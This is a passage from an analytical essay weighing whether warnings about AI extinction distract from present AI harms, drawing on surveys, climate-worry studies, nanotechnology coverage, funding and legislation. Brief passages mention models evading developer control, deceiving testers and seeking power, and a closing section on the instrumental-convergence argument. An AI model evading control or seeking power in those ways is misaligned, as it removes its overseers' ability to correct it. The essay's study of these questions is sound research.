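Hoes and Gilardi gave people the headlines, which removed the competition for attention that the distraction claim is about. A newspaper that runs an extinction story on its front page may have no room there for one about a biased hiring program, so its readers never see the second story. The best comparison would therefore be between people who read about extinction and people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi chart both groups' average ratings but don't report an estimate of the difference.

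Rating scales also don't force people to choose between concerns. A participant can give extinction and job loss ten out of ten each, but a legislator with limited time has to prioritise. The researchers asked some participants to rank outcomes, and they measured support for AI policies and whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, though nobody had to give up money. The article reports only capability, likelihood and impact, so readers can't tell whether anyone's priorities or behaviour changed.

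Reading five short items is also very little exposure compared with years of news. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a stronger intervention, a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. Afterwards, 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who attend a talk about extinction are hardly typical, and the study did not test displacement. But it suggests that longer exposure can change opinion considerably, so it would be worth repeating the Zurich experiments with weeks of reading. No direct replication of those experiments seems to exist.

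Later writers have mostly accepted the result for individuals but left the question open for institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, contrasts it with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments count against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but provide little evidence about funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

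Distraction could also happen without any change in what the public fears. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, attracts investment, and gives technology executives a larger part in the debate. They doubt most of it, because the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply and may also have caused the talk of extinction. They grant that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. A survey of newspaper readers could not show whether extinction warnings gave those executives their influence.

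Talented people are scarce as well. In a 2023 *Washington Post* article about elite universities "fixated on the AI apocalypse", critics complained that students obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and neglected many others. A student who spends a career on superintelligence can't also spend it on preventing fraud, but whether this is a loss to fraud prevention depends on what the student would have done instead.

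### COVID-19 and concern about climate change

Climate researchers have tested the hypothesis that people have a finite pool of worry far more often than AI researchers have. The COVID-19 pandemic gave them an unusually good opportunity because it arrived suddenly, frightened almost everyone and was unrelated to people's views on climate change. If worry is finite, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply in 2020.

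In Britain, concern about climate change barely changed after COVID-19 arrived. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Surveying the same people twice reduces the risk of mistaking a difference between two samples for a change in opinion. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents were slightly more convinced than before that climate change was real, and they considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19 to the future of the world by 55 to 33 per cent.

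Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets, and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. New tweets about the virus account for little of the drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5 per cent of all tweets, and adding that many would have reduced the climate share only to about 0.143 per cent. Web searches fell too, although the University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) makes the fall look steeper by starting from the peak that followed Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations.

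*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-authored, studied worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change, a pattern the researchers summarized as "worry begets worry".

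In the news and Twitter data, attention to climate change and terrorism fell as attention to the virus rose, but attention to the economy and unemployment also rose. The virus was destroying jobs, so stories about it led naturally to stories about unemployment, as Alexander's model of complements predicts. Extinction and misuse are both dangers of AI, often of the same product, so coverage of one may likewise increase coverage of the other. It might also crowd the other out, as coverage of the virus did to climate change. The pandemic can't show which pattern AI follows, and direct records of attention to AI, such as those Erich Grunewald has collected, are better evidence.

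Studies disagree about whether worry is limited. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research that found less concern about climate change in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008, and a small decline in Norway during the pandemic. Other research found that concern rose across several European countries. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent part of people's pool of worry in the decade between the recession and the pandemic. If so, the result may not apply to newer and less settled concerns, and most people formed their opinions about AI more recently than their opinions about the climate.

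Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey is a more extreme test. In autumn 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 Ukrainians and asked how much the war had affected them and how worried they were about suffering climate-related bad weather in the next three years. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, about 56 per cent were highly worried about the weather, compared with about 44 per cent of those it had affected least. Being deeply affected by the war evidently did not stop people from worrying about the weather. But nobody surveyed them before the invasion, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions, so the result does not show that the war made people more worried about the climate.

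The most useful result for critics comes from a large European experiment by Genschel and colleagues, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite. Messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression produced less support for climate policies than messages about the climate alone. People may stay worried about a problem but become less willing to act on it when reminded of another.

### Why worry and attention can come apart

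People can read only one article at a time, and a front page has limited space, so attention to one topic leaves less for others. Worry, at least as surveys measure it, is more like an opinion, which a person can hold while thinking about something else. A parent who has spent all week worrying about a virus can still say in a survey that climate change is terrifying.

Asking people about climate change draws their attention to it, even after the news has stopped doing so. Surveys may therefore show steady concern about a problem that hardly anyone has thought about for months. Weber's original claim was about worry as a feeling that makes people act, whereas Evensen and colleagues asked mostly about what people believed. They acknowledge that future work should measure feelings more directly.

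The evidence on worry suggests that talk of extinction will not make the public indifferent to fraud, deepfakes or lost jobs. This is only partial evidence against the distraction claim, because people who still care about these harms but no longer hear about them may put little pressure on anyone to deal with them.

### What the public fears, and what moves it to act

Public opinion about AI shows the same gap between concern and priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to communicate AI risk, reports that people broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank AI low compared with other public issues. A poll about AI alone will make it look like a much higher priority than it is.

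One widely quoted trend comes from the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even though campaigners were talking more about existential risk. The post does not give the wording of the questions or indicate whether it changed between the two years, and a change could easily produce a difference that large. The figures also appear to predate the break-ins of 2026. If the fall is real, it is bad news for people who campaign about extinction, and it makes it harder to argue that their campaign has made the public preoccupied with doomsday.

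Seismic also co-wrote the communication study with the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which summarises it in *From catastrophic to concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Their explanation is partly psychological. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. This resembles Weber's account of global warming, which most people also knew only from descriptions. The explanation fits less well with the Harvard event, where a long discussion persuaded most of the audience. But the audience could agree that something should be a global priority without doing anything about it, and these campaigners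 want people who will write to a politician.

The result both weakens and supports the distraction claim. A message that moves hardly anyone is unlikely to draw many volunteers away from other causes, but it can still displace news coverage of a story that might have moved the public.

The Centre for Future Generations and its partners want to build on everyday concerns until voters demand structural measures against AI's risks in general. They do not conclude that campaigners should forget about catastrophe, and their plan assumes that near-term and long-term concern reinforce each other. Their test supports starting with everyday concerns, since people do respond more to jobs and children. It can't show that someone who joins a campaign about children's chatbots will later support controls on superintelligence, and a politician might well satisfy that person with a law about chatbots.

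## Media coverage, funding and law as records of attention

Newspapers, grant lists and laws are a better test than surveys of whether institutions neglect present harms when extinction is in the news, because they show where attention and money went rather than what people say about AI when asked. An argument about nanotechnology twenty years ago took much the same form as the one about AI, and enough time has passed to see how it turned out.

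### Grey goo and the abuse of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at roughly the scale of molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined robots the size of bacteria that would build products molecule by molecule. He also described a disaster, which became famous as "grey goo", in which they copied themselves without limit and consumed living things as raw material.

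In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper arguing that self-copying robots were unnecessary because simple robot arms in a factory could do the same work, and that an arm outside the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), added that scaremongering about grey goo was drawing attention from deliberate abuse of the technology. Phoenix worried that such factories could produce powerful weapons in unprecedented numbers, leading to an arms race or a war. He wanted policy researchers to treat deliberate abuse as the main concern and runaway copying as a more distant one.

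This is very close to what critics of superintelligence say when they compare a speculative danger with a present one. Phoenix and Drexler, however, were comparing two speculative dangers, because molecular factories did not exist in 2004.

They gave engineering reasons why a runaway robot would be difficult and pointless to build, but the press release had no figures on news coverage, research or policy to show that grey goo had displaced anything. A week later, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, also without figures. He had described it so that people dazzled by the benefits of nanotechnology would think about the risks too, and he wished he had chosen a less catchy name.

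Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, searched 29 American and British newspapers and two news agencies for the years 2000 to 2009. They found 367 articles that discussed health or environmental risks from nanotechnology, and 105 of these mentioned runaway technology. It appeared in 49.6 per cent of the British articles and 18.5 per cent of the American ones. Prince Charles had publicly raised concerns about nanotechnology, and British newspapers covered him extensively. After 2004 the runaway machines faded from the news, and journalists wrote more about regulation and the health effects of tiny particles.

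Phoenix and Drexler probably didn't cause that change, although it looks like a success for them. Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology*, date the decisive change to May 2004, when the reinsurance company Swiss Re published a report linking the risks of nanotubes with those of asbestos. Phoenix and Drexler's paper appeared a month later. The new coverage was also mostly about toxic particles, whereas Phoenix had wanted people to discuss weapons.

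Grey goo was a small part of nanotechnology coverage. The same newspapers and agencies published more than 6,200 articles that mentioned nanotechnology, and the 105 articles were less than 2 per cent of that total. (The search may have missed articles about grey goo that didn't mention health or the environment.) Most of the coverage was favourable. In an analysis described in the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*, almost 71 per cent of American news items mentioned a benefit and 24 per cent mentioned a risk, most often the risk of losing money on an investment. Friedman suggested to Chemistry World that newspapers had lost their science writers, and that the remaining reporters found it easier to rewrite a press release than to investigate. Enthusiastic coverage is more likely than grey goo to have crowded out serious discussion of nanotechnology's dangers, if anything did.

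None of the American newspapers in Friedman and Egolf's study covered a 2009 case in which two workers had died and five had become seriously ill at a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. Grey goo had mostly disappeared from the news years earlier, so it can't explain why the newspapers ignored this real harm.

Phoenix later described another way a frightening scenario can do damage. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he still considered weapons the main danger and estimated global spending on molecular manufacturing at about $1 million a year. He thought that leaders of mainstream nanotechnology had turned against the field because they feared its perceived risks would cost them government funding. If he was right, grey goo discredited the serious discussion, and counting newspaper articles would not reveal that damage. This seems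 less likely with AI, because the heads of several leading AI companies have signed warnings about extinction.

### Grunewald's records from 2023

In 2023 Erich Grunewald complained that people kept asserting or denying the distraction claim about AI without checking it. He then collected the records he could find from before and after that spring, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI training and the Center for AI Safety's statement made extinction a prominent topic. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

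Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought it weak because a summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers and the organisers had said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

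The bills are weaker evidence of attention than the executive order. A member of Congress can introduce a bill with little effort, and most bills never become law, while officials had to do real work to produce the order.

Grunewald also examined Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He estimated how much interest in existential risk raised or lowered interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, after allowing for general interest in AI. The table gives the results in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic usually vary. A rise of 0.3 would take searches for a topic from their average level to one that they are below about 62 per cent of the time.

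| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |

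The other nine estimates, like the one for algorithmic bias, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Grunewald concluded that existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with the possible exception of copyright, though his figures also show a small fall for AI ethics. Interest therefore fell for two subjects and rose for two critics of the industry. One explanation is that reporters writing about extinction asked well-known critics for comment, which made the critics more famous without increasing interest in the harms they wanted to discuss. But four results are too few to establish a pattern, and most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI.

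The estimates also depend on the unrealistic assumption that only general interest in AI affects searches for both existential risk and the other topics at the same time. A dramatic new product or a congressional hearing could easily affect both. Grunewald acknowledged this and called the evidence weak.

His Twitter follower figures are consistent with the rises in the table. Critics of present AI gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction stories as before it, and three of them, including Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained many at once.

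Funding for work on the present harms of AI also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of present AI, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

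These grants make an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about slower effects, because foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. The organisations Grunewald checked were also among the best known in their field, and small, obscure groups would probably lose funding first if money were becoming scarce.

### Growth can hide displacement

Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI one year and 5,000 the next. Articles about present harms rise from 200 to 600, and articles about extinction rise from 10 to 500. A defender of the extinction stories can argue that they displaced nothing, because coverage of present harms tripled, while a critic can argue that they displaced a great deal, because present harms fell from 20 to 12 per cent of AI coverage.

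Neither conclusion follows, because both depend on how many articles about present harms would have appeared if nobody had written about extinction. If 700 would have appeared, the extinction stories displaced 100. If 500 would have appeared, the extinction stories led to 100 more, perhaps because editors who became interested in one danger of AI commissioned stories about others. The published articles are the same in both cases. Similarly, in Grunewald's estimate for copyright, interest rose by 1.3 standard deviations even though interest in existential risk was supposedly pulling it down by 0.3.

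Research on agenda-setting gives some reason to expect displacement. Friedman and Egolf summarise its basic finding as the public's tendency to attach importance to the issues that the news emphasises. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that issues compete for this emphasis because every institution has a limited "carrying capacity", such as a newspaper's pages or a committee's days for hearings. Their argument concerns institutions, whereas Hoes and Gilardi tested individual readers.

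Attention is more limited in some places than in others. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that a legislature can handle many issues at once by giving them to separate committees, but its leaders and the full chamber have to take up major issues more or less one at a time. If they are right, attention to extinction should displace attention to present harms mainly in presidents' speeches, major debates and summits. Grunewald's records fit this reasonably well, since Congress had room for many bills and the clearest sign of crowding out was at an international summit.

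The most convincing way to detect displacement is to find an event that fills the news for reasons unrelated to the problem it displaces. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. They found that the U.S. government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics do not change how much help disaster victims need, so the likely explanation is that the Games reduced news coverage of the disasters and officials responded to that coverage.

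This is good evidence that one story can reduce the coverage and money another receives. It doesn't show that stories about extinction do this to stories about deepfakes, because those are both dangers of AI, whereas sport and earthquakes are unrelated. A similar study of AI, which nobody seems to have published, would need an event that suddenly increased coverage of extinction and had no connection with present harms.

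### The Distraction Argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' case as a formal argument. In slightly simplified words, it runs:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
   - it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
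   - it leads politicians to concentrate their proposed laws on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.

The conclusion is that discussion of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and his co-authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Besides their doubts about investment, they note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates without predicting disaster, usually by playing risks down.

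These records contain little evidence that AI companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. These cases suggest that companies react to present embarrassments and would rather say less about risks of any kind. But they are only two examples, and a company could do both and still prefer to talk to legislators about superintelligence.

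The paper's example of a politician is California Governor Gavin Newsom, who did the opposite of what the argument predicts when he signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and his co-authors also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one risk can increase attention to another. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but nearly useless against a system that escapes control. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

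This is a fair verdict on the argument they analyse. Critics have mostly asserted that talk of extinction causes these effects, and the paper is right to ask for evidence. However, the formal version is easier to refute than it needs to be. It lists four effects when a critic might need only one, and it leaves out the simplest mechanism, which is that editors and officials have limited time. The paper's evidence that attention to present harms has held up also comes largely from Grunewald, so it does not independently confirm his results. (One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.)

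### Shares of news and research

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative effects from 16,312 of these articles, and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks.

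Existential risk therefore came fifth out of six, even though the period included the wave of extinction stories in 2023. It is hard to argue from this ranking that extinction dominated coverage of AI's dangers. But the ranking covers almost three years and could obscure a few weeks when extinction filled the front pages, and those may be the weeks that mattered to politicians. Paywalls and missing pages also prevented the researchers from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected.

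Misuse gets plenty of attention compared with other types of AI risk. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), it ranks second among the types of risk in the news, and 71 per cent of the academic papers in MIT's AI Risk Repository mention it. That percentage suggests that academics have not overlooked misuse, but it is a poor measure of how much they research it, because a paper that mentions misuse may say little about it.

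Good news about AI may again be the main competitor for space. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, which found that most coverage of AI was positive and focused on economics. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) examined 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* before chatbots became popular, and found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculation.

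The OECD's monitor of AI incidents shows different trends for totals and shares. The OECD's description of the monitor, *AIM*, says that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation by the OECD's team, reports instead that the number of incidents is rising while their rate relative to AI events in general is stable. Neither source shows harm taking up a growing share of AI news. Extinction stories could be partly responsible, but so could articles about new products, share prices and data centres, and the monitor can't distinguish between them.

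Present harms also compete with one another for attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides reported incidents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some themes' share of coverage has grown while others' has shrunk. A drop in privacy's share, for example, may be due to increased coverage of deepfakes.

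By 2026 the categories of present harm and existential risk had become harder to separate. In its review of incidents reported from February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) found that deepfake scams were still prominent, alongside a distinct cluster of incidents involving AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, an article about a real break-in could also be about losing control of AI. Someone counting articles would have to decide which category it belonged in, and the result might depend on that decision.

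Funding is harder to track because few people have compared grants for the two concerns over time. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic says that three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. The critic gives no amounts and does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or fraud.

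Still, new money can compete with old causes indirectly. Suppose a donor who would never have paid for work on bias instead pays for fifty people to lobby a legislature about superintelligence. A campaign against bias keeps all its funding, but its two lobbyists now have to compete with fifty others for meetings with the same politicians. This displacement would not appear in Grunewald's lists of grants, but it might appear in a record of politicians' meetings.

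### Laws sorted by the concern they address

Laws are a better record of political priorities than bills or speeches, because passing a law takes time and usually provokes opposition. The table sorts several recent measures by the concern they mainly address.

| Measure | What happened | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| California's deepfake bills (2024) | Newsom signed them | Misuse of today's systems |
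| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Newsom vetoed it | Catastrophes involving the largest models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Newsom signed it | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery (2026) | Applies from December 2026 | Misuse of today's systems |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | The EU delayed them in 2026 | Mistakes and unfair decisions by today's systems |

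SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Newsom said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that, by concentrating on major models, it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. Despite the long and bitter debate over the bill, California still passed laws on deepfakes in the same session, so legislation on present harms, if anything, fared better that year than legislation on catastrophic ones.

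A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control, so the published plans have to deal with both misuse and misalignment. Two weeks later Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots, meant to protect children and people at risk of suicide. California at least seems able to legislate on both concerns at once.

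The European record supports critics more strongly. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December. The same amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, where a biased or faulty system can seriously damage someone's life. People who might have benefited have to wait at least another year.

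The EU's rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most powerful ones, had already taken effect on schedule in August 2025 when it postponed its rules on everyday harm. A critic could point to this contrast, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. The European Commission said it sought the delay because technical standards were not ready and companies needed simpler rules. Businesses had pressed for relief, and they would have objected to the paperwork even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

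In the United States, both concerns lost federal support under an administration hostile to regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed both its provisions on bias and its safety tests for powerful models. In March, WIRED reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, had told its outside research partners to drop references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their agreement.

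### The British institute drops bias

The clearest documented case of present harms losing attention comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crime.

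Because the institute had a limited number of researchers, this was a choice between concerns, of the kind that Hilgartner and Bosk's account predicts. Someone worried about biased hiring software had reason to be disappointed. But the concerns chosen over bias included harms that were already happening, as well as extinction. Among the crimes the government mentioned were fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

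The change therefore moved attention from some present harms to others, as well as towards more extreme dangers. Someone who thinks misuse deserves priority might well approve of it. The institute also continued long-term work, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on preventing misalignment. When the government announced the new name, it did not say how many people had been working on bias, so it is unclear how much research it gave up.

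## Whether ranking the two concerns is a sound strategy

The British institute had too few researchers to work on everything, so it had to choose. Funders, legislatures and students planning a career face the same kind of choice, and many of them begin by asking which concern is larger. They need to know where additional effort would do the most good, and the size of a problem doesn't settle that, because a huge problem may already have plenty of people working on it, or there may be nothing useful to do about it.

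### Dividing 100 units of effort

Suppose a government has 100 units of effort to divide between two problems, A and B. People do the most useful work first, so the benefit grows only with the square root of the effort, and four times the effort does twice as much good. For the same effort, work on A does twice as much good as work on B. If A receives *x* units, the total benefit is

2√*x* + √(100 − *x*)

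The next unit adds about 1/√*x* if it goes to A and 1/(2√(100 − *x*)) if it goes to B. At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the government could gain by moving a unit from one problem to the other. So √*x* = 2√(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 80.

The 80:20 split produces a benefit of 22.4, compared with 21.2 from an equal split and 20 from putting all the effort into A. A government that correctly ranks A first but then ignores B therefore does worse than one that splits its effort equally without ranking them.

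Giving nearly everything to one problem is justified if it is valuable enough relative to the other. If A is *r* times as valuable as B, the best split is *r*² to 1, so a problem ten times as valuable should get about 99 of the 100 units.

The answer also changes if returns never diminish. Suppose every unit spent on A adds 2 to the benefit and every unit spent on B adds 1. The government should then spend everything on A, for a total of 200 instead of the 180 from an 80:20 split. It should do the same even if A were only 1 per cent better. This is a poor model of a whole field of research but a good one for a small donor, who has too little money to use up the best opportunities. Such a donor can reasonably give everything to one cause, and a student can specialise, without believing that everyone else should do the same.

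The best way to divide funding also depends on what others have already funded. Suppose others have put 90 units into A and nothing into B. A funder with the last 10 units should spend them all on B, even if she agrees that A is twice as valuable, because nobody has yet done the easy work on B.

Each side says its own concern is the neglected one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Futures Project calls the first complaint false, saying that papers on concerns like bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences.

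Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI safety. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define the field as only or mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from future systems, and by that definition research on bias isn't safety research. If the ten-to-one figure is right, the square-root rule would justify that ratio only if work on present harms were about 3.2 times as valuable. But the figure is an advocate's estimate and doesn't measure research on criminal misuse of AI, so present misuse and long-term risk could both be neglected.

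### When nobody knows how likely the danger is

A now stands for the misuse of today's AI, and B for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Nobody knows how valuable work on B is, because nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. The table shows the total benefit of four splits if work on B is worth a tenth as much as in the first example, the same, or ten times as much.

| Units for A and B | B worth 0.1 | B worth 1 | B worth 10 |
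|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 80 and 20 | 18.3 | 22.4 | 62.6 |
| 50 and 50 | 14.8 | 21.2 | 84.9 |
| 0 and 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |

Compared with putting all effort into A, the 80:20 split loses about 8 per cent of the benefit if the catastrophe turns out to be a minor concern, and triples the benefit if it turns out to be a major one. Splitting the effort therefore limits the harm of being wrong while giving up little. This holds for the long-term camp too, since a person who is sure that B matters most loses only about 15 per cent of the benefit by dividing the effort equally.

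Critics distrust calculations of this kind because anyone can change the answer by making a bolder guess, as the same numbers show. If the three values for B are equally likely, their average is 3.7, and the formula assigns B about 77 of the 100 units. Nearly all of that comes from the highest value, which may well have the least evidence behind it.

### The case for present harms first

People who work on present harms can find out whether they are succeeding. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and now leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which was known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to commercial success, which is plausible, although a handful of companies is too small a sample to establish it.

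Their other example, social media, shows the limits of this argument. Critics have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but the research is still inconclusive and regulators have been slow to act. It is harder to trace a teenager's depression to a feed than an injury to the car that caused it. A harm can therefore be present for years without producing much feedback, while some work on future systems, such as testing whether a model deceives its testers, produces feedback within days.

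Feedback from minor failures also helps only if companies wait for it before giving AI more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it an important one. The AI Futures Project responds by citing Grok, which started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. X soon restored it, and people went on asking it factual questions.

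The case also rests on doubt about long-term probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in the same way. They say nuclear war is not, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether it will happen.

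The AI Futures Project objects that anyone who could see the future would put the probability of both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 per cent, and that everyone else has to work with incomplete knowledge in both cases. The distinction still seems useful, but it doesn't justify neglecting a risk. If research could show that a risk is zero, the research is worth doing, and the astronomers responded to their 2 per cent estimate by making more observations. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal. They mainly object to acting on the probabilities as though they were reliable, especially by restricting people's freedom.

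In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes one of the arguments that the probabilities rest on. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals might seek it, and might take it from humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but says that money is useful to him too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would want power so badly, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

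Some researchers have tried to prove something close to this mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent choosing between shutting down, which leads to a single outcome, and carrying on, which leads to many. Most ways of assigning values to the outcomes then favour carrying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most agents would go to Dreamland. This would give developers an easy way to make AI harmless, unless a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. In that case, counting outcomes is little help in predicting what agents will do.

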